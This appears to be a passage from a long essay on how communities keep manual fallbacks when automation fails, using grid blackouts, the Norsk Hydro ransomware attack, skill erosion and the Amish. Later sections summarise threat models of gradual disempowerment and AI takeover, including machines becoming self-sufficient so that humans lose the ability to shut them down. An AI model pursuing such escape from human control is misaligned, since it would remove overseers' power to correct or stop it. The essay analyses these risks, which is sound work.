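A company can't rely on its operators to see a failure coming. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Some plants made operators write readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

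Bainbridge also reported a worry that employers were relying on skills the first supervisors of automated plants had gained by running them by hand, which later recruits would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

She drew on other researchers' experiments and her knowledge of real plants, but she did not measure how often handovers fail or how long people can keep a service going by hand. Three large failures since 2015, none of which involved a learned model, give some idea.

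### Getting the power back

On 23 December 2015, a cyber-attack cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. It affected at least 27 substations, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*. The companies restored power before their control systems worked again. Operators switched it back on by hand at the substations, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that the longest outages lasted six hours.

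The three companies restored electricity within a few hours, but they went without their usual means of control for at least two months. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert issued on 25 February, reported that all three were still running under constraints. They could restore the supply so quickly only because the switches could still be worked by hand and they still had staff who knew how to do it.

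The Iberian blackout was far larger. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Investigators traced the collapse to a rapid rise in voltage, with no attacker involved. Operators cannot restart a dead grid all at once, because generation has to match demand at every step and most power stations need outside electricity to start. They begin with a few stations that can start alone, which engineers call a black start, then connect some customers to each and join these small islands together. They can also import power. Spain and Portugal used hydroelectric stations and help from France and Morocco, according to a report from the German university FAU (2025).

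Hernani, near the French border, was the first substation to come back, at 12:43. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, had all its substations live by 4:00 the next morning and had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 7:00. Portugal's grid was fully back at 0:22.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report of an expert panel of European regulators and grid operators, describes many problems during the restoration. Black starts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Telephone links failed at distribution companies and power stations. Some isolated sections of the grid were hard to keep stable because solar and wind plants that nobody could control were feeding power into them.

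The CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. It judged the recovery "swift and effective" but warned that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the power stations in the contingency plans were unavailable on the day. The operators improvised well, but they also had a working grid next door. If the collapse had spread across France, Spain would have depended much more on its own black starts, several of which failed.

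People decided which lines to connect and in what order, while automatic regulators kept each generator steady, so this restart was less manual than Ukraine's. Spain's main employers' federation estimated that the blackout cost €1.6 billion. For months afterwards, Red Eléctrica kept extra gas-fired stations running to steady the voltage, which added to electricity bills.

### Running a factory on paper

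The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to manage without its computers for much longer. On 19 March 2019 a cyber-attack hit its offices and plants in 40 countries, and the company shut down its whole network. Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to that network. But they had lost their order books and customer lists, so staff at many of them did not know what to make or where to send it.

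The company's largest aluminium plant of its kind, at Cressona in Pennsylvania, had more than 50,000 dies, the steel plates that shape the metal, and workers normally relied on software to find the right one. Without it, staff telephoned customers to ask what they had ordered, bought up printers from a local shop and printed a form for each job. Salespeople, who couldn't sell without their computers, put on safety gear and carried the forms to the machines. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* also describes how the company paid 5,000 workers in Brazil by copying the previous month's payroll, which was about 90 per cent accurate.

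The Hydro plants that coped best with the cyber-attack had paper records. A sales manager in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. The attack came on a Tuesday, and his plant carried on almost as normal. In Hamburg, a team had printed a list of its 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. British staff drew plans with pencils and rulers and sent them by fax.

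In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, a senior vice president, says the company had automated some equipment so thoroughly that nobody on the staff had ever run it manually. Retired workers came back to help. Molland cites headlines about pensioners saving the company but doesn't go that far himself. BloombergQuint describes a still smaller role for them, at least at the Magnor plant, where they helped print and sort orders. Even so, Molland thought the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and would benefit from restoring some manual controls.

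Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reported that the worst-hit division was making about 85 per cent of its normal output five weeks after the attack. Molland said most of the group worked without computers or mobile phones for six to eight weeks. When a reporter visited that September, the company still had not fully recovered.

Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, or about $92 million at the June 2019 exchange rate. The early estimates show how much adaptation helped. *Norsk Hydro's Core Profit Plunges 82% After March Cyber Attack, Brazilian Spill* (Solsvik, 2019) gives a cost of 300 to 350 million kroner for the first quarter, which included only 13 days of the crisis, and a forecast of 200 to 250 million for the whole of the next quarter. At the midpoints of these ranges, the cost fell from about 25 million kroner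 a day to 2.5 million. Some of the early cost may have been one-off repairs, but the drop roughly fits what Keohane and Nye call high sensitivity and much lower vulnerability.

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Iberia, 2025 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Three companies' distribution networks | The grids of two countries | A company's computer network |
| What people did | Switched substations on site | Restarted the grid in sections | Used paper, fax and manual controls |
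| Main service back | Within 6 hours | Within about 18 hours | 85% of output after 5 weeks in the worst-hit division |
| After-effects | Constrained for at least 2 months | Months of extra gas-fired generation | Incomplete recovery after 6 months |
| Reported cost | About 225,000 customers cut off | €1.6 billion | About NOK 800 million |

Working by hand for two months takes many more people than working by hand for an evening. Suppose an electricity company has to keep two people at each of 27 substations. It would need 54 people for one shift. To staff the substations round the clock, it would have to cover 168 hours a week at each post, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 227 people in all, with no allowance for illness. Few companies that have automated their substations still employ that many people who could do the job.

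When automation is down for weeks, a company also has to pay wages, order parts and send bills, and staff who gladly worked through the first weekend get tired. Jo De Vliegher, Hydro's chief information officer, credited the recovery to employees who worked overtime and switched roles without complaint, and said that a company without such willing staff might not survive. To judge how long it could keep going, a community has to check both its equipment and its people.

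### What happens to skills that people stop using

The clearest evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used AI for only some examinations, depending on the date.

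The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

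This was an observational comparison of two periods, so something other than AI could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have missed more. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the workload or the patients may have changed, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

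Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. A doctor who expects to have the software back the next day may look less carefully in the meantime. That care could return within days if the software were removed for good, whereas a lost skill would take much longer to relearn. A stronger study would introduce the software at different centres on randomly chosen dates, then remove it and keep measuring the doctors' performance.

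*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who usually let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks.

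So Bainbridge was probably right about knowledge and somewhat too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for pilots who had first learned to fly by hand. The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how much thinking can matter. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. In 2013, the American aviation regulator advised airlines to give pilots more practice at flying manually.

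People who start out with automation may never gain the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. One short exercise cannot show the effects of years of such work, but the result supports the worry that later generations may not learn to do the job by hand.

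### Keeping a fallback ready

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that sounded laughable, she wrote, the company had to provide a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic and expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

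Hydro had detailed plans, and its cyber-attack drills helped it mobilise quickly, but nobody had imagined losing nearly everything at once. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended realistic tests of black-start stations every three years, joint exercises for grid operators, distributors and large users at least as often, and telephone links that would keep working for 24 hours in a blackout. These recommendations are voluntary. A test every three years will reveal a broken generator, but three years is a long time between practices for operators, who may change jobs before the next one.

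Another safeguard is backup controls that do not rely on software, such as a float valve that closes when a water tank is full. After the Ukrainian attack, the US senators Angus King and Jim Risch argued that American utilities should consider bringing back some of this older technology. Congress passed their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer companies to look for weaknesses and study ways to isolate the most important equipment, including the use of analogue and non-digital controls.

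The Act led mostly to documents. A task force under the Act classified weaknesses in control systems, and in June 2022 the Department of Energy published a National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which encourages engineers to design equipment so that a digital failure cannot cause the worst physical damage. That is sensible advice, but the Act did not require any utility to install manual controls. Norway's stricter hydropower rules require a company to keep its hydropower systems separate from its general computer network, and Hydro's power stations escaped the attack that stopped its factories.

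The Nordic countries have also passed rules on payment, because food in shops is of little use if people cannot pay for it. Since October 2024, Norwegian consumers have had a stronger right to pay up to 20,000 kroner in cash at most businesses with staffed premises. Danish law requires most staffed shops to accept cash during the day. Sweden's central bank set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for a system that would let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a communications failure of up to seven days.

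An offline card payment works because the terminal can check the customer's PIN against the chip on the card. It stores the payment and sends it to the bank once the connection returns. Somebody has to bear the risk that the account is empty, and the terminal still needs electricity. Cash works without electricity, but people must have it at home before the power fails. Norwegians use cash for only a few per cent of their shop purchases. As fewer people use it, banks have less reason to supply it and shops to stock change. A law that makes shops take cash every day helps keep it usable as a fallback, much as an hour of manual control in each shift helps keep an operator in practice.

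All this costs money, and sometimes the practice does harm. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year. With AI, its doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients. Without it, they find them in 25 per cent if they are in practice and 20 per cent if they are not. If they always use AI, they find 300 patients with adenomas. If they do one examination in five without it to stay in practice, they find 290, so keeping the skill means missing ten patients a year. During an outage, doctors who had kept in practice would find adenomas in five more patients per hundred than doctors who had not. Outages would therefore have to affect 200 examinations a year, a fifth of the total, for the hospital to break even.

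On those invented figures, the practice isn't worth it as insurance against outages, especially as the hospital could postpone most examinations until the software worked again. It might still be worth it if doctors out of practice also failed to catch what the AI missed. Practice is worth it for water and electricity, because people can't go long without water and one long failure can do enormous damage. A sensible society would let many skills go and pay to keep the few it needs to supply essential resources when automation fails.

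### When no person is fast enough

Some automation has no manual fallback. A modern grid works only because machines balance it second by second, which people could not do even with training. The heavy spinning parts of generators store energy that can briefly cover a sudden shortfall, and they slow down as they release it. Red Eléctrica reports that ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, recommends storing at least two seconds' worth of output. On an isolated grid running at 30 gigawatts, that is 60 gigawatt-seconds.

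If a grid with 60 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning generators loses 3 gigawatts of generation, the generators start to slow. European grids normally run at 50 hertz and start cutting off customers automatically at about 49. That 2 per cent fall in speed uses up about 4 per cent of the stored energy, or 2.4 gigawatt-seconds. If nothing else responds, the generators reach 49 hertz in 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 seconds, which is too little time for an operator to act.

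In Spain, people could not act fast enough. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, devices that lower the grid's voltage. At 12:32, a minute before the blackout, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel wants the switching automated, which seems right, because requiring a human decision made the supply less secure. An automatic switch can follow a fixed rule and needs no AI.

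Bainbridge had accepted this point. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For such systems, as for relays, delegation is reversible only in the sense that people can replace the fast machine with another, but they should also be able to shut the system down safely and restart it.

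Manual fallback doesn't require people to balance the whole grid by hand, which weakens the argument that it is impossible. The Ukrainian operators switched substations on while automatic equipment elsewhere kept the frequency steady. In a restart, people can work with small, isolated sections of the grid, add customers gradually and keep plenty of generation in reserve, which gives them minutes to think between steps. They run a simpler and more wasteful grid until they can rebuild the efficient one.

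That option could become more limited if solar panels and batteries replace most of the hydroelectric and gas-fired stations that now anchor a restart. The islands would then depend on the software in thousands of inverters, and the events of April 2025 showed that uncontrolled solar plants can disrupt an island. Engineers can design inverters to start a dead grid and hold its voltage, but somebody has to require this and test it before a blackout.

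Customers also have to get through the hours that a restart takes. A town with a water tank on a hill could have waited out the 18 hours in Spain without anyone balancing supply and demand, as long as somebody had stored a day's water beforehand and it could reach the taps without pumps.

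## Could a community that opts out survive an economy that no longer needs people?

A town with a full water tank and hand-worked valves can get through a breakdown. It would need a different kind of protection if the machines kept working and their owners no longer wanted the townspeople as workers, customers or taxpayers. Communities that limit technology already depend on forbearance, meaning that others who could interfere with them choose not to. Their survival in such an economy would depend largely on why others leave them alone now and whether those reasons would last.

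### What American law allows the Amish

Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a county court fined three fathers $5 each for withdrawing two 15-year-olds and a 14-year-old. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents by six votes to one. It accepted that high school would threaten their way of life and held that a state's interest in education does not outweigh every other interest. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and ignored the children's. His objection matters to any community that opts out, because the community lasts only if its children stay, and a child who leaves school at 14 may find it harder to leave the community later.

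The Amish also believe they have a religious duty to support their own old and needy members, and that it is wrong to pay into Social Security, the national pension scheme, or take money from it. In the late 1950s the government collected the tax by force. Time's *Ohio Unto Caesar* reports that federal officials seized 28 head of livestock from 15 Amish farmers in Ohio and took cash from 50 others. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people in 1965.

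To qualify for the exemption, applicants must belong to a recognised religious group that objects to insurance and provides for its dependent members. The Social Security Administration also requires them to give up all rights to benefits. The group must have existed continuously since 31 December 1950, a condition quoted in *Varga v. United States* (1979), a tax case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. A community that forms today to avoid AI could not qualify, however well it looked after its members.

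In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to go further than Congress had. The government had billed an Amish farmer and carpenter more than $27,000 for Social Security taxes he hadn't paid over several years of employing other Amish people. The Court agreed that the tax conflicted with his faith but held that the Constitution did not excuse him, because the tax system could not work if religious groups could refuse to pay for whatever they opposed. It added that believers who choose to go into business cannot impose their own limits on the laws that bind everyone else in that business.

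Justice John Paul Stevens thought that excusing the Amish would probably save the government money, since they would give up benefits worth more than the taxes. He still voted against the farmer because other groups would make similar claims. The rules have since become a little more generous. Wages are also exempt if both the worker and the employer hold the exemption, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals Exempt From Social Security Taxes* (2016).

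vLex's *Lee v. United States Government* carries the lower court's opinion in the same case, which described the Amish as recipients of "legislative and judicial grace". "Grace" is a good word for the tax exemption, which Congress could repeal by an ordinary vote. The schooling decision gives firmer protection, because a state legislature cannot override it, although a later Supreme Court could. The lower court also recalled that the justices in *Yoder* had praised the Amish as a successful community that rejects public welfare. Both exemptions went to a small group that asked for little, and a group that was large or expensive to support might not get them.

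### Cash for the land

The Amish must pay property tax, including the share that funds public schools. Even a family that grows all its own food needs cash for this every year, which is one reason a very traditional farmer still needs a buyer for his milk. If an owner does not pay, the county can eventually sell the land.

For young couples, the price of land is a bigger obstacle than the tax. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish Realtor* cites a local banker who has seen farmland there rise from $8,000 to $20,000 an acre in a little over three decades, which would take the price of 60 acres from $480,000 to $1.2 million. Much of that rise was general inflation, but the price farmers get for milk rose far less. In Marketplace's *Amish farmers become progressive to compete* (2012), Donald Kraybill puts the typical cost of setting up an Amish farm of 50 to 60 acres at $2 million. WITF's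 *A squeeze and a vision* (2019) reports that only about a third of the county's Amish were still farming.

WWRN's *Taxes, land costs, speeders* reports that about ten Amish and Mennonite farmers asked a county commission to stop land costs from rising and to lower farm taxes. One of them doubted that the Amish would stay in Lancaster County much longer. Pennsylvania already lets farmers apply to have their land taxed on its value as farmland rather than its value to a developer. So the Amish there rely on forbearance from the tax office as well as from judges. The rival bidders for land were housebuilders, other farmers and often other Amish families, so AI played no part in this.

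### Peoples who make everything they use

Some Indigenous peoples avoid all lasting contact with outsiders and make nearly everything they use, so they are much closer to self-sufficiency than any Amish church. In October 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 such uncontacted groups in ten countries, nearly all of them in the Amazon. It warned that half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies acted. It estimated that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining about 40 per cent and large-scale farming about 20 per cent.

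Nobody can take a census of people who avoid visitors, so the count relies on footprints, abandoned camps, aerial photographs and neighbours' reports. Governments are more cautious, and Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency has confirmed only 28 of the 114 reports of isolated groups it has recorded. The ten-year forecast is a campaigner's warning, not a calculation, but the danger is real because many isolated people have no immunity to influenza or measles. In past cases, first contact killed half a group or more within a few years.

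These peoples need no goods from anyone, but they need somebody to keep others out. India forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive off visitors with arrows. In March 2025 an American landed there anyway, and the police arrested him after he left. The islanders' arrows could not stop a logging company that had the government's permission.

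Governments also withdraw this protection, or never grant it. In September 2025 a commission in Peru voted eight to five against creating a reserve of more than a million hectares for isolated groups near the Brazilian border, after a campaign of about twenty years. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, companies mine nickel for steel and electric-car batteries in the forest of the Hongana Manyawa, some of whom have no contact with outsiders. The companies want the ore under the forest and do not need the people who live there as workers or customers.

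### How people in general could stop being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could leave most of humanity in a comparably weak position, even if no AI system ever rebelled. They claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also had to look after people because they could not run without them.

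In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it.

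AI could remove the economy's need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into others. AI might eventually do almost all of them. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that did the same would fall behind its rivals. This could happen even if nobody wanted the final result. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of good wages would not show that the worry was mistaken.

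People's political power could then weaken too. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections might continue, but politicians could rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and automated police could stop protests before they grew. The state could share out the new wealth, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

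The best evidence for this step comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. The Gulf monarchies fit this description, though most treat their own citizens generously. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy with a strong civil service before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. But even Norway has always needed most of its people to work, and there is no example yet of a country where that need has disappeared.

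Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, writes about AI systems that seize power, but his terms are also useful for describing how far such a decline might go. Humanity is "disenfranchised" if it loses its influence over how civilisation develops, and people are "incapacitated" if they can no longer get food and shelter or build a good life. The people of North Sentinel Island have no influence on civilisation but seem able to live as they wish, so the first condition need not bring the second. A community that opts out has largely accepted disenfranchisement already, so its survival depends on avoiding incapacitation. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

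### Being outbid for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues think people might struggle to meet basic needs even in a very rich economy. Food, housing and electricity require land, energy or raw materials. If AI-run businesses could earn more from the same field or power station, they would bid up its price, and people whose incomes did not keep pace would have to do without.

Suppose a village called Rowan has 200 people who rent 400 hectares at €300 a hectare, or €120,000 a year. They grow their own food and earn €600,000 a year from cheese and furniture. Medicine, tools and fuel cost €300,000, so they can spend at most €300,000 on land. Then companies start to build solar farms and data centres nearby, and rents rise by 7 per cent a year while Rowan's income stays the same. After n years the rent is

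€120,000 × 1.07ⁿ

which passes €300,000 after 14 years. If Rowan's income and its other costs both grew by 2 per cent a year, this would take 20 years. The village could also give up half its land and keep only the 200 hectares it needs for food.

| Rowan's position (invented figures) | Cost of land today | Years until the village cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 400 hectares | €120,000 | 14 |
| Rents only the 200 hectares it needs | €60,000 | 24 |
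| Owns 400 hectares, taxed at a fifth of the market rent | €24,000 | 38 |
| Owns 400 hectares, taxed on their value for farming | €24,000 | Never, while the tax law lasts |

Owners are better off than even the third row suggests, because their land is becoming more valuable. If land sells for 25 times its annual rent, the tax is 0.8 per cent of its price, so Rowan could pay the whole bill by selling less than 1 per cent of its land each year. Rising prices do much more harm to tenants and to young people who have yet to buy. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years, so a settlement that owns all its farms today would have to buy as much land again within a generation to keep everybody farming.

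Duvenaud describes a later and more political danger. In his example, a family has opted out and lives in great comfort on an acre of land. The rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that it considers more deserving. The threat to the family is that people or machines will stop respecting its right to the acre, not that someone will outbid it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no decisive argument that this would happen. He thought it plausible that property rights would survive and that keeping people alive would be very cheap, even though he put the chance of humanity losing much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent.

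Duvenaud compares future property owners with the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the new wealth. The economic comparison is weaker than it looks, because English landowners suffered badly from the 1870s when cheap imported grain reduced farm rents, whereas in his scenario land becomes scarcer and its owners should gain. The political comparison fits better, since the landowners also lost control of Parliament, which later taxed their estates heavily when they died.

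Owning land would not protect Rowan from another danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, that markets stop supplying things only people need. If people had little money to spend, the last maker of hand pumps or antibiotics might close. Rowan would then have only its stocks and whatever it could make or repair, and it would last only until the first essential item ran out, as in Turyshev's settlement.

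### Dependence that reinforces itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement" with AI that a society might be unable to undo even if it noticed the danger. Once some firms let AI manage their operations, others need AI just to keep up. They hand over emails first, then projects, and later whole supply chains that no person could manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to take the work back. Eventually, switching AI off would do too much harm because most people's livelihoods would stop with it, as they would if the power grid were shut down.

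The first half of this argument is convincing. Birch became more vulnerable in a similar way when it scrapped its valves, and there is some evidence that people lose skills they no longer practise. But dependence can be reversible even when ending it overnight would do serious harm. Nobody could safely shut down a national grid tomorrow, yet a country can replace its power stations over thirty years. Similarly, a society could withdraw AI from one service at a time and retrain people, as long as some people still knew how to do the work.

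Competition would be the main obstacle, because a company that pays to keep people in practice has higher costs than one that does not. Within a country, a law that applies to every company removes this disadvantage, as the Nordic rules on cash do for shops. Competition between countries is much harder to address. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its own security, and this may be the strongest part of their case.

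AI systems also depend on people. They run on chips that people design and make, in buildings that people wire and repair, with electricity from power stations that people maintain. By Emerson's equation, this dependence gives people power over anyone who wants AI to keep running, and would give them power over the AI systems themselves if those systems ever pursued aims of their own.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes how that power could decline. He imagines machines building an industry in space, at first with precision parts and tools imported from Earth. As they made more of these themselves, people's ability to shut them down would shrink in stages. He sees this as grounds for optimism, because machines that still needed human industry would have good reason to cooperate with it. By the same logic, that incentive would probably weaken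 as they came to need human industry less.

Self-sufficiency should be as hard for machines as it is for people, so machines might need people to make their last few parts for a long time. That would give leverage only to the few people who make those parts, such as engineers in chip factories. A village that sells cheese would have none, and would depend on those engineers, or their government, to use their leverage on everyone's behalf.

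### How far away is this?

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but says in *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain how likely any version of it is. Both views are judgements, since nobody has a tested way to calculate the odds.

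Adoption figures show that the economy of 2026 is still far from this scenario. About 22 per cent of American firms now report using AI, up from 18 per cent on the same US Census Bureau question eight months earlier. Large companies are further ahead. In its August 2026 survey, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

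Businesses that use AI may also still need people. A builder who lets a chatbot write his quotations counts as a user and still employs bricklayers. The scenario requires labour's share of income to fall from about 60 per cent towards zero, and even universal use of today's tools would not necessarily cause that. The figures are weaker evidence about the 2040s. If wages do rise before they collapse, labour's share of income may be a late warning sign, so Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

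### Would people need to be useful?

Critics can accept that machines will do nearly all the work and still deny that people will lose their votes or land once they are no longer useful. One reply is that property and law can outlast economic need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensions for people who have stopped working and on care for people with severe disabilities who may never work. The Amish could keep their children out of high school because of a constitutional principle, not because Wisconsin's economy needed them to.

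These cases show that people protect others for reasons besides usefulness. But in each case the state still needed most of its population, and pensioners have working children who vote. Isolated peoples are a harsher test, because they have never been useful to the states around them. Brazil's 1988 constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to their traditional lands, and this has kept many groups alive, but loggers and miners often break the law where nobody enforces it. Legal rights can protect people the economy doesn't need, as long as somebody with power keeps enforcing those rights.

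The economy may also lose almost nothing by leaving such communities alone. On this view, people might be useless to the economy, but competition would not squeeze out everything useless. A hectare for every Amish person in the United States would come to about 400,000 hectares, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the country's farmland. Losing that land would make little difference to an economy a hundred times larger than today's.

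That seems right about the total, but the total does not decide what happens to a particular piece of land. Peru could afford to leave the forest on its Brazilian border untouched, but the loggers who want it weigh the value of its timber against their own costs, whatever the size of the national economy. A government that can easily afford to set land aside must still stop people who would gain from taking it. The cost also rises with the number of people who opt out, which worried the Supreme Court in *Lee*. If half the population wanted a hectare each and a share of the electricity, the cost would no longer be trivial.

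Economists also argue from comparative advantage that people would still have something to sell if machines were better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 10 tables or 100 crates in an hour, and a person can make one table or two crates. Each table the machine makes means 10 fewer crates, but each table the person makes means only two fewer. If the person sells tables to the machine's owner for five crates each, both gain. The person gets five crates for an hour's work instead of two, and the owner gives up five crates for a table instead of 10.

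In theory, trade is still worthwhile, but people may not earn enough from it to live on. If companies can build as many machines as they like and run each for 50 cents an hour, a table costs them 5 cents to make. Nobody will then pay a person more than 5 cents for a table, or for the hour spent making it. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that pay could stay high because computing power will be limited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable jobs. That would help while the limit lasted, but it would not lower the price of land. The people of Rowan need land more than wages, because with enough of it they could go on feeding themselves and trading with one another much as they do now.

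AI might protect people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep pace with other machines. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that advanced AI will help people solve these problems as one objection to worrying about them. On this view, people could keep their influence even though they are slower and understand less than machines. A delegate could read a thousand-page planning law overnight and warn Rowan that its tax relief was about to end. But a solar company could afford a delegate too, probably a better one, so the village might be no stronger against the company than before.

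A community that refuses AI would also have to decide whether it could accept such help. The Amish have faced a similar question, because they generally will not go to court to defend themselves. A Lutheran pastor, William Lindholm, organised a committee of outsiders that took up the Wisconsin fathers' case and found them a lawyer. A church that lets its members hire drivers but not own cars might also let a sympathetic outsider use AI to argue on its behalf, but it would rely on the outsider's goodwill as well as the government's.
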